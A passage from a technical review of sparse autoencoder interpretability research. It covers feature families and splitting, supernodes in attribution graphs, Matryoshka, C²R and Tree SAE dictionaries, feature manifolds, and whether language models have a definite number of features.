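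A parent–child ratio is weak evidence of a hierarchy unless it is well above 1, because the spanning tree tends to produce ratios above 1. When two children share a parent, the link between them can't be stronger than either child's link to the parent, or the tree would have kept it instead. The astronomy families have ratios well above 1. In the widest machine learning dictionary, children fire with one another nearly as often as with their parent, yet this dictionary has the largest share of latents in clean families, so a group of latents can evidently share a topic without having a broad parent latent.

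### When neighbours are not family

The San Francisco example also shows how far families and neighbourhoods can differ. A dictionary can represent its shared direction and eleven specific ones in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | Cosine, parent and child | Cosine, two children | Which latents fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent covers the shared part and each child adds only its specific part | 0 | 0 | Parent with each child |
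| The parent stays silent whenever a child fires (absorption) | 0.89 | 0.80 | None |
| The children have replaced the parent | No parent | 0.80 | None |

In the top row, the family algorithm would find the hierarchy, but a search for similar directions would miss it. In the bottom row, the search would find the children of a complete split because they are close neighbours. The family algorithm would miss them because they never fire on the same token and have no surviving parent to connect them. Since sparsity favours the lower two arrangements, neighbourhoods should be better than families at finding splits, at least when firing together means firing on the same token.

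In the middle row, absorption leaves the parent and child close in direction. But real absorption can involve two latents with almost unrelated directions, as with the "short" latent in Gemma, and neither method would find such a pair.

Differences between encoder vectors can keep close siblings from firing on one another's tokens, as with the base64 latents. "Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders" reports some evidence of this. In one of its dictionaries, the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions averaged 0.57 and tended to be slightly lower for latents with a very close neighbour. This makes sense, because the encoder has to focus on what differs between near-identical siblings to tell them apart.

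The same study found families in the firing patterns but no meaningful groups in the decoder weights. It used the method that Gao and colleagues had used to find two groups of latents occupying different dimensions. That method could miss many small clusters of similar directions, so the result doesn't rule out neighbourhoods like those seen in Sonnet.

The size of the window also affects which latents count as firing together. Latents for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge may never fire on the same token but often fire in the same travel article, so counting by article could put them in one family, while counting by token would not.

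Two latents can have similar directions and firing patterns but different descriptions. The study compared its astronomy and machine learning dictionaries and found ten pairs of latents with a cosine above 0.95 but little apparent overlap in meaning. One pair was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". The average activation similarity of the ten pairs was 0.91, so the two latents in a pair fired on much the same abstracts. Their descriptions may differ because each was based on abstracts from a single field, which would make a more general latent look specialised. Zhang and colleagues argue that a direction alone doesn't specify a concept, because researchers interpret a latent through the examples that activate it, and these pairs suggest that the choice of examples can also mislead researchers.

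Neighbourhoods have a practical advantage in dictionaries with millions of latents because a latent's decoder direction is available immediately, however rarely it fires. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would fire only about 80 times in a billion tokens, which leaves very little data for estimating which other latents fire with it.

### Lobes, crystals and the shape of the whole dictionary

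In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents that fire together also have similar directions. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and recorded which latents fired in each block of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They compared several measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables) matched the geometry best.

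They used only these correlations to divide the latents into groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for scientific papers and one for short messages and dialogue. The researchers chose the number of lobes, so the numbers two and three aren't findings about the dictionary.

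Two tests examined whether the lobes correspond to regions of decoder space. The first grouped latents separately by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how well these groups matched the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. The second trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

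Those figures rule out chance, but they don't show that the two groupings are nearly identical. With 16,000 latents, even modest agreement can be many standard deviations from zero. The comparison is also coarse. Both tests will succeed if directions for code differ from directions for English prose, even if the groupings by firing and by direction don't match for any small family.

The phi coefficient also works poorly for finding the children of a split. Two latents that each fire in 0.1% of blocks, but never in the same one, have a phi of about −0.001, almost the same as for two unrelated latents. A lobe can still include both if each fires alongside the same third latent. Li and colleagues found that latents with closer directions generally had higher phi coefficients, more clearly in the middle of the model than at the start, so direction and firing are also related at smaller scales.

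"The Geometry of Concepts" also describes a search for regular relationships between latents, which it calls crystals. If the step from Austria to Vienna is the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern, the four directions form a parallelogram, and the common step represents "capital of". The search among decoder directions found mostly noise. The model's own activations for pairs of words showed that irrelevant properties were interfering. At the earliest layer, the largest of these was word length, which distorts the parallelogram because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names.

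Removing the interfering directions with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. But this method looks for directions that separate known groups while keeping each group compact, so some improvement was guaranteed. The improvement was also in activations, not latents, so the existence of crystals among latents remains unproven.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues examined how evenly the decoder directions fill the space by measuring the variance along each principal axis, ranked from largest to smallest. In the middle of the model, the variance fell roughly as the axis's rank to the power −0.47, so the hundredth axis had about 11% of the variance of the first. Near the beginning and end of the model, the hundredth axis had about a third of the variance of the first. Random directions would be spread much more evenly.

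This uneven spread affects which baseline is fair for judging neighbourhoods. In their Llama case study, He et al. used random directions as the baseline. If real decoder directions concentrate along certain axes, unrelated latents will often be closer together than random directions are. A fairer baseline would use random directions with the same uneven spread as the dictionary.

Li and colleagues don't explain why any of this structure arises. They also question whether single latents are the most natural units to study, because groups of latents are interpretable too and single latents keep splitting as dictionaries get wider.

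### Supernodes

Some researchers work with groups of latents. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a way to map the steps by which a model responds to a particular prompt. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what those blocks compute. This produces an attribution graph whose nodes include the active latents and whose links show how strongly they influence one another and the output.

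Attribution graphs are hard to read. Even after simplification, the graph for a short prompt can have thousands of nodes, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. If a topic has split into many latents, several of them may play the same part in a response. Researchers have therefore combined related latents into "supernodes", usually by hand.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group latents into supernodes based on their descriptions. By automated measures, these supernodes were as easy to interpret as those made by people. In 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, the method found a supernode for the required intermediate step, such as working out which state a city is in.

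Groups can also reveal something unexpected. On one prompt that didn't mention water, the method found active supernodes related to rivers. When the researchers let Gemma-2-2B continue the text, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that these supernodes were active because the model was about to name a river. One continuation is weak evidence, but it does check the interpretation against the model's behaviour instead of relying on the wording of a label.

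Feature families may also allow control over a whole topic. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used its latents to adjust searches for scientific papers. Turning down an entire family worked better than asking a language model to rewrite the query, but turning up a family did not. This suggests that emphasising a general topic doesn't require activating all of its narrow latents. Researchers may also need to group latents when no single one means much alone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that dictionaries divide curved structures among many latents, which researchers should analyse together.

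### Structure that comes from the grouping

A grouping method will return groups whether or not the model has them. The family algorithm can only return tree-like links, and the lobe method returns as many lobes as the researcher requests. A person or language model that groups features by their descriptions will tend to form categories that are familiar from language.

The automated supernode method is especially prone to this because it ignores each latent's layer and token position, and how latents influence each other. It might group two latents labelled "Texas" even if one only detects the word in the prompt and the other helps produce the answer. Rule-based grouping has weaknesses too. The probe-prompting method, described in the post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, classifies latents using hand-chosen thresholds on their responses to test prompts, then groups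 those with matching labels, so different thresholds could produce different supernodes.

A high interpretability score doesn't show that a grouping is correct, since several incompatible groupings of the same latents could all have sensible descriptions. Intervening on the latents would be a better test. If turning off each member of a "Texas" supernode separately has a similar effect, treating them as a unit loses little information. But if turning off one member changes the answer and turning off another doesn't, the grouping hides a distinction that the model uses. An easier control would be to give the grouper descriptions of latents taken at random from unrelated prompts and count how many supernodes it still proposes with confidence.

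## Dictionaries trained to keep broad latents beside fine ones

Grouping latents after training can't restore a broad latent that training has removed. But if the loss causes splitting and absorption, as the calculations above suggest, a different loss should produce a different dictionary. Researchers have tested this with Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations at several widths at once. Of two later methods, C²R penalises spreading a feature over similar latents, and Tree SAE assigns latents to explicit parents.

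### Nested prefixes

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a single dictionary whose latents have a fixed order. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers choose a set M of widths, up to the full one. For each width m in M, the first m latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the others:

x̂ₘ = b + Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

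The loss adds up the errors of all these prefixes:

L(x) = Σₘ∈M ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

A small extra term revives dead latents. The dictionary enforces sparsity with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch but lets the number for each token vary.

Each latent has one activation per token, and every prefix containing it uses that value. So a broad latent can't be active for the narrow prefix and inactive for the full dictionary.

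The San Francisco example, with its shared direction and eleven specific parts, shows why this keeps early latents broad. Suppose the smallest prefix has one latent and the full dictionary has room for eleven more:

| Arrangement | Error of the one-latent prefix | Error at full width | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad latent, then eleven refinements | 0.23 | 0 | 2 |
| Eleven specific latents and no broad one | 1.14 | 0 | 1 |

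An ordinary loss includes only the error at full width, so sparsity favours the bottom row. The nested loss also includes the prefix's error, which is much lower in the top row. But the top row uses an extra active latent that could have reconstructed something else, so nested dictionaries should reconstruct activations slightly less well at the same L0.

The early latents don't necessarily match the parent features exactly. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that the argument that they do needs an extra assumption about the data or the optimisation. In the earlier example, "short" made up a tenth of the "starts with S" cases. With prefixes of one and two latents, and ignoring sparsity, the nested loss is lowest when the broad latent tilts about 3 degrees towards "short". If "short" made up a quarter of the cases, the tilt would be about 9 degrees. This tilt is a mild form of hedging, caused here by the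 small prefix.

The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which released dictionaries of about 32,000 latents with a smallest prefix of only 128, also mentions hedging. It shows an early latent that fires often and seems to mark prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, but very noisily.

### Less absorption for slightly more error

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known tree of features. As in the earlier toy experiments, an ordinary autoencoder's parent latents stopped firing when their child latents fired. The nested autoencoder recovered the true feature directions almost exactly.

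The same contrast appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and a broad latent that still fired on both.

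The main experiment used the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Ordinary BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, but explained variance dropped by two percentage points and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, replacing Gemma's activations with the nested reconstruction harmed its predictions about as little as the ordinary reconstruction did.

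The researchers also measured how well individual latents could classify text by profession, sentiment, language, code or news topic in 35 yes-or-no tasks. Nested dictionaries beat ordinary BatchTopK ones at every sparsity level tested. As width increased from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the nested dictionaries improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

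Variations on the loss provide more direct evidence that the objective is responsible, because absorption changes with the strength of the nesting pressure. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the narrow prefixes less weight, which moves the loss closer to the ordinary one, predictions improved but absorption got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Increasing the number to ten reduced absorption slightly but made predictions considerably worse.

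Peter and Søgaard (2025) got less favourable results in an independent test, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They also trained nested dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. These reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK dictionaries, but a language model's descriptions predicted the activations of nested latents less well than those of TopK latents. Bussmann and colleagues had found no such disadvantage when they compared nested dictionaries with BatchTopK ones.

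This could be because Peter and Søgaard used a much earlier layer and a tenth as much training text, and their smallest prefix already had 16,384 latents. Within their nested dictionaries, the innermost latents were the easiest to predict, with an average correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.57 for the outermost. The loss of interpretability may therefore be mostly in the fine latents.

### Penalising a feature spread over several latents

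In *C²R* (cross-sample consistency regularisation), Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the dictionary unordered and add a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty depends on how each latent fires across a batch of tokens, whereas L1 and TopK treat each token separately.

Let Zᵢ be the list of latent i's activations over the batch and ‖Zᵢ‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. Let n(i) be the latent whose decoder direction is closest to latent i's, and ρᵢ their cosine, or zero if that is negative. The penalty is the average over all latents of

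ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zₙ₍ᵢ₎‖)

Suppose one latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens. Its total activation is 100 and its ‖Z‖ is 10. If four latents each fire with strength 1 on a different 25 of those tokens, their total activation is still 100, so an L1 penalty on activation doesn't change. But each latent's ‖Z‖ is 5, so the sum of the norms rises to 20. Splitting a latent into n equal parts multiplies this sum by √n. The factor ρᵢ² applies the penalty mainly to latents with similar directions, so that unrelated latents don't merge.

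Jin and colleagues also offer a conditional mathematical guarantee against absorption, which concerns the sum of the two lengths for a parent and a child. If r is the parent's energy on tokens without the child, divided by the energy of the child's own component, the sum is lowest when the child latent carries a fraction 1/(1 + √r) of the parent's component, rather than none of it.

In Gemma-2-2B the median r was about 82, which gives a fraction of about a tenth. The sum therefore discourages heavy absorption but slightly favours a little of it. It discouraged absorption in 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs, and most of the exceptions involved little absorption. Because of the factor ρᵢ², the penalty also falls when similar directions move apart.

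The main comparison used dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 100. It included OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. These are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the first two measures:

| | Absorption | Latents per letter | Cosine with nearest latent | Prediction score |
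|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

The prediction score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves Gemma's predictions unchanged and 0 if it harms them as much as setting the activations to zero. C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption without lowering this score, while Matryoshka removes about four fifths and lowers it slightly. Matryoshka's absorption rate is about half of C²R's in Jin and colleagues' own figures, although they write that C²R has the best absorption in this comparison.

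The evidence on splitting is weaker. BatchTopK needed only 1.10 latents per letter here, so there was little splitting to remove, and its confidence interval overlaps C²R's. The intervals for absorption under C²R and OrtSAE also overlap, so much of C²R's benefit may come from pushing directions apart, which both methods do. The low cosines are not independent evidence of better latents, since both methods directly penalize high cosines.

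Absorption fell steadily as the penalty increased, from 0.193 at the weakest setting to 0.043 at the strongest, where predictions began to get worse. This again fits the claim that the objective controls absorption.

Jin and colleagues also tested C²R on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, C²R lowered absorption from 0.147 to 0.041, and Matryoshka lowered it to 0.035. In Qwen, the ordinary dictionary's absorption was already only 0.007, which left little to improve. C²R also lost some prediction quality there, nearly as much as Matryoshka.

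### Links between parents and children

Matryoshka dictionaries and those trained with C²R don't record which fine latent belongs to which broad one, so researchers have to infer the links afterwards. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) makes these links part of the dictionary.

They arrange the latents in two or four levels. Each latent below the top level has either one parent in a higher level or no parent. If a latent's parent does not fire, the dictionary sets that latent's activation to zero. Training uses the nested loss, and each prefix adds another level.

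A child latent assigned to an unsuitable parent may never fire, so during training the method periodically moves dead latents to parents whose tokens have accumulated the most reconstruction error. A latent must fire at least once in 50,000 tokens to receive children. Halfway through training, the method detaches the remaining dead latents from their parents so they can fire freely.

The researchers trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, with an L0 between 32 and 80. They also trained dictionaries of 6,144 and 49,152 latents, but at those widths they compared Tree SAE only with Matryoshka. They report that Tree SAE reduced absorption and splitting about as much as Matryoshka, and reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and ordinary TopK dictionaries. If this result holds in larger models, enforcing a hierarchy may not always make reconstruction worse.

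The gate guarantees that child latents fire only when their parents do, so this nesting isn't a finding about GPT-2. Cao and colleagues show that this kind of nesting can also be meaningless. One latent in their dictionary fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fires only when the time latent does, but the time latent is barely active on those tokens. Another latent has no clear meaning and fires on about 20% of all tokens, so it appears to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

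Cao and colleagues therefore add a test of decoder directions. They train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to be among the five closest to the probe's. The time latent fails this test as a parent of the political one. In samples of 100 parents from each dictionary, more of Tree SAE's pairs passed than of the pairs inferred from firing patterns in the other dictionaries. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of Tree SAE's links still fail and that its rigid structure leaves more dead latents than other designs.

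A tree also can't give a latent two parents, but some latents described in earlier sections naturally have two, such as the one for "the" in physics and the one for the prefix "tw" in Gemma. Tree SAE has to assign each of them one parent, and the child can't fire when that parent is inactive. Matryoshka doesn't have this limitation because its ordering allows both parents to come before the child.

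### Gemma Scope 2 and the widths tested

Google DeepMind has used nested training on a larger scale. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company's *Gemma Scope* page confirms that these dictionaries were trained with the Matryoshka method. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents from the release, describes the method as an additional loss.

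Nested training has therefore reached at least 262,000 latents, a quarter of the width of the narrowest Sonnet dictionary. The method remains untested at that width, because no known study compares a nested dictionary that wide with an ordinary one of equal width trained on the same activations.

| Method | Widest reported comparison with ordinary dictionaries | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 65,536 | Gemma-2-2B |
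| C²R | 65,536 | Gemma-2-2B |
| Tree SAE | 24,576 | GPT-2 small |

A newer study, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), may extend the first row. It trains Matryoshka dictionaries as baselines on Gemma-2-2B. Its training settings cover widths up to about 524,000, but they don't show whether the Matryoshka baselines were that wide. Those baselines were trained on 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used.

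### A hierarchy the model may not have

These methods can keep a broad latent whether or not the model has a matching feature. Nested training could even create a broad latent that matches no feature. For example, suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and nothing in common. Each occurs on 10% of tokens, and they occur together on 5%.

With one latent per feature, a one-latent prefix has an average error of 0.10, and the full dictionary has an average of 0.20 active latents (L0). The first latent could instead point midway between the features and fire on either, with two more latents correcting the result when only one feature is present. Reconstruction at full width is still perfect, but the prefix's error falls to 0.05 and L0 rises to 0.25. The nested loss can therefore favour a "parent" for features that merely occur together. If the features were independent,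 the error would fall only to 0.09 and L0 would rise to 0.37, so an invented parent would rarely be worthwhile.

C²R carries the opposite risk of pushing apart or merging two real features because their directions are fairly similar. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this needs further study.

The artificial tree in the Matryoshka study doesn't address the objection, because its data were hierarchical. A useful control would be to train the same autoencoder on correlated features that have no parents and count the broad latents it still learns.

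Models trained on board games offer a partial check, because researchers can list many board features in advance. On a chess model, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for nested dictionaries at an L0 up to about 150, and slightly worse results above that. They suggest that these higher values are too high for a model with only 512 dimensions. Board features may also have little hierarchy to recover, in which case the result is mainly evidence that nesting did no great harm at low L0.

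Supporters can reply that nested dictionaries explain less of the activations' variance but, at higher L0, preserve Gemma's output about as well as ordinary ones. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the nested dictionaries' latents may better match what the model represents. But similar outputs show only that the missing variance has little effect on them. The broad latents could still be convenient summaries that the model doesn't use as units.

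Tests that remove latents provide slightly stronger evidence. In one test, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from text in which profession and gender are correlated, then switch off the latents for gender. If the dictionary separates gender from profession, the classifier should then rely less on gender. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, Matryoshka scored 0.117 on this test, C²R 0.105 and BatchTopK 0.035. These results support the practical value of the broad latents, but people chose the categories, and the test measures a classifier's accuracy instead of the language model's own behaviour.

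In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) argue that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and vary between training runs. They repeatedly score the latents in the smallest prefix by their estimated effect on Gemma's next-token predictions, keep the few that account for 90% of the total, and retrain the rest of a 65,000-latent dictionary.

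The sixth and seventh cycles both selected the same 197 latents. This suggests that a fairly small set of early latents matters consistently to the model's predictions. But each cycle copied and froze the selected latents' encoder vectors, so their repeated selection doesn't show that an independent run would find them.

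## Whether a true number of features exists

A training objective can preserve a broad latent or split it, so the number of latents on a topic depends partly on the objective. This makes it hard to infer the number of features from the number of latents. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which implies that a definite number of features exists. Other researchers have since taken more cautious positions, and some doubt that the number is meaningful.

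### Four positions and three questions

The dispute involves three questions: whether the model has discrete features, each with its own direction; whether a sparse autoencoder recovers them; and whether the count stabilizes as researchers vary the width, random seed and sparsity. A stable count doesn't answer the first two questions, because every training run could make the same mistake. The count could also vary even if the model has discrete features, because training could keep missing some of them.

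The 2023 conjecture answers yes to all three questions, provided the dictionary is large enough.

Templeton and colleagues believe that Sonnet has far more features than they found. They have no estimate of the total, don't know how they would recognise a complete set, and are unsure whether that is "even the right frame." They expect that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. If so, the count might never settle at any dictionary width that is practical to train, whether or not a true number exists.

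Leask and colleagues look for canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They conclude from stitching and meta-SAEs that no single dictionary width provides such a set, and they advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task. The answer to the questions about recovery and stability is therefore no. Whether the model itself has a true set of features remains open, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

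The remaining position is that some features are continuous or have several dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines how such features would affect dictionaries. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of lying along one direction. A dictionary can cover a curve with ten latents or a thousand, so the number of latents would reflect how finely the dictionary divides the curve.

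### What an infinitely wide dictionary would contain

Gao and colleagues point out a problem with taking the conjecture literally. If a dictionary has infinitely many latents and their decoder directions fill the space densely, some latent points in almost exactly the direction of any given activation. Reconstruction is then perfect even if only one latent may fire on each token, because that latent's strength can match the activation's length. But the dictionary is "completely structure-less and uninteresting". In the same limit, a TopK dictionary initialized as theirs are is already optimal before training, so it can't contain anything learned from the model.

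A defender of the conjecture could reasonably reply that the right dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features. Researchers would then need another way to find that number, because reconstruction and sparsity don't show when to stop adding latents.

Under an L1 penalty, splitting stops in some cases. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. He also showed that adding a latent can lower the loss only if some activation's reconstruction error is larger than a threshold set by the penalty. For data like the cross, the method therefore finds a definite number of features.

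Language model activations are unlikely to be so simple, because features occur together at varying strengths. Suppose a model has only two features, with perpendicular directions a and b. When both are present, the activation can point anywhere between a and b. Two latents can reconstruct every case exactly, but a single latent pointing in the same direction as the activation needs less total activation, as in Dorrell's argument about very wide dictionaries. The penalty therefore keeps favouring extra latents between a and b. No finite number of them covers every angle exactly, so splitting would continue indefinitely even though the model has only two features.

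### The error that width does not remove

If a finite set of features were nearly complete, reconstruction error might show it. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of fully trained GPT-4 dictionaries with n latents, k of them active, using the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The right-hand term doesn't contain n, so in the formula no increase in width can remove it. This is the irreducible loss. The formula gives these values:

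| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 1.0 million | 16.8 million | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, about a fifth of the variance remains unexplained however wide the dictionary is, and halving the error above that floor requires a dictionary about 70 times as wide.

Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect an irreducible term, but including one improved their fits substantially. They suggest that the activations contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. The term can't be a true limit, since an infinitely wide dictionary has no error, but noise could look like one because its error falls so slowly with width. With one active latent, the error on random directions in d dimensions falls roughly as n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of latents. In GPT-2's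 768 dimensions, doubling the width would reduce the error by about 0.2%, and reducing it to 20% would take around 10²⁷⁰ latents.

We can't infer the number of features from the irreducible term, or even that any are missing. If the term is noise, even a dictionary containing every feature would leave it unexplained. If it comes from curved features or from properties that are active on most tokens, a sparse dictionary may be unsuited to representing that part of the activation.

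The rest of the curve is also hard to interpret, because the error could fall smoothly even if the number of features were finite. One might expect the error to stop falling once every feature had a latent, and the smooth formula has no such point. But the fit wouldn't reach that point if there were more features than latents in the widest fitted dictionary. A limit on active latents could also hide it, because latents for combinations of features would keep lowering the error after every feature had its own.

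Gao and colleagues also found that autoencoders trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error with the same number of latents active, and that their error fell more slowly as latents were added. This may well be because larger models have more features, as Templeton and colleagues' position implies, but they could equally have more unstructured variation to reconstruct.

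### Weekdays on a circle

The day of the week is the best-known candidate for a feature with more than one dimension. According to Leask and colleagues' summary, Engels et al. (2024) found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose combined reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle.

Circular representations make features hard to count. In an idealised case, the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle. One could describe them as a single circular feature or as two coordinates. A dictionary could use four latents, one for each direction along two axes, with at most two active at once, or seven latents, one for each day. All of these reproduce the seven points exactly, so reconstruction accuracy gives no reason to prefer one count over another.

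Counting the seven latents would not reveal the days' order around a circle, but a researcher could find it by comparing the latents' decoder directions. Neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62, and days three steps apart a cosine of −0.90.

A quantity that can take any position on a circle has no single right number of latents, unlike the day of the week, which has only seven values. If n evenly spaced latents cover the circle and one fires at a time, the average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius for eight latents and 0.6% for 24. The error keeps shrinking as n grows but never reaches zero.

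### When latents accumulate on a curved feature

Michaud and colleagues model dictionary training as dividing a fixed total of N latents among features. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, which leave a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when the feature is present. Training minimises the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ) over all features. This model assumes that features have perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, so it leaves out absorption and composition.

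A discrete feature of fixed strength gains nothing from a second latent. The best dictionary of N latents therefore gives one to each of the N most common features, so its width equals the number of features it represents. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with the finding that Sonnet's dictionaries gained latents for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

Adding latents can keep lowering the loss on a curved feature. Four latents reconstruct a circle exactly, but their total activation averages 1.27 times the radius, while many narrow latents can bring that average close to the radius. In a toy experiment with an L1 penalty, the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle. The concern is that a dictionary could use up its latents on a common curved feature and never represent rarer features.

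How bad this gets depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the ith most common feature fall as i^−(1+α), and let the loss on each feature fall as n^−β:

- If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and an ever larger share of latents goes to features that already have some.

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With that β and α = 0.5, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents would find only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation where the most common feature was curved and all the others were discrete, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The other 97 million or so latents all covered the curved feature.

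Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that whether real dictionaries behave like this is unresolved. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they found that a latent's firing frequency falls as its rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74, which they take to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because the exponent in their notation is 1 + α, which would make α about −0.4 or −0.3. A negative α would mean that discovery keeps pace with width, at least between the 100th and 10,000th most frequent latents, the range they measured. But if splitting has altered the latents' frequencies, they may be a poor guide to the features' frequencies.

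The frequency rule for Sonnet can't settle the question either. In the bad case, the formulas imply that the frequency a concept needs to get a latent falls as N^−(1+β). With β = 0.05 and N counting only alive latents, it would fall about 12.9-fold between the narrowest and widest Sonnet dictionaries. The published rule, roughly one over the number of alive latents, gives 11.4-fold. Concepts could therefore gain latents at about the observed rate even if most of the dictionary went to a few curved features.

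The strongest evidence that real dictionaries avoid this comes from varying the strength of a feature. When Michaud and colleagues let the length of the activations range from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider varying lengths more realistic and note that Engels et al. saw such variation in practice. The result held for both ReLU autoencoders and JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own learned threshold.

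A likely reason is that an encoder with a threshold can't select a narrow range of angles when activations vary in length. To fire on an activation of length 0.5 that points along its encoder direction, a latent needs a threshold below 0.5. It will then also fire on activations of length 2 that point up to 75 degrees away from that direction. This restriction may also prevent some of the endless splitting in Dorrell's theory, which lets activations take any non-negative values. TopK might not be restricted in the same way, because it ranks latents against one another and lengthening the activation needn't change the ranking. The result may therefore not carry over to the GPT-4 dictionary.

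Decoder directions provide another check, because neighbouring latents crowded onto a circle would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope. In a dictionary of about 262,000 latents, they examined some with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in each case the neighbour was dead. This is good evidence against heavy crowding on simple curves, but weaker evidence against crowding on higher-dimensional surfaces, because 10,000 directions spread evenly over a sphere in seven dimensions are still more than 25 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.9.

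### The same data and different latents

The most direct test of whether a dictionary's count and content are stable is to repeat the training run, changing only the random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder vector and decoder direction both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were shared between dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

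They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

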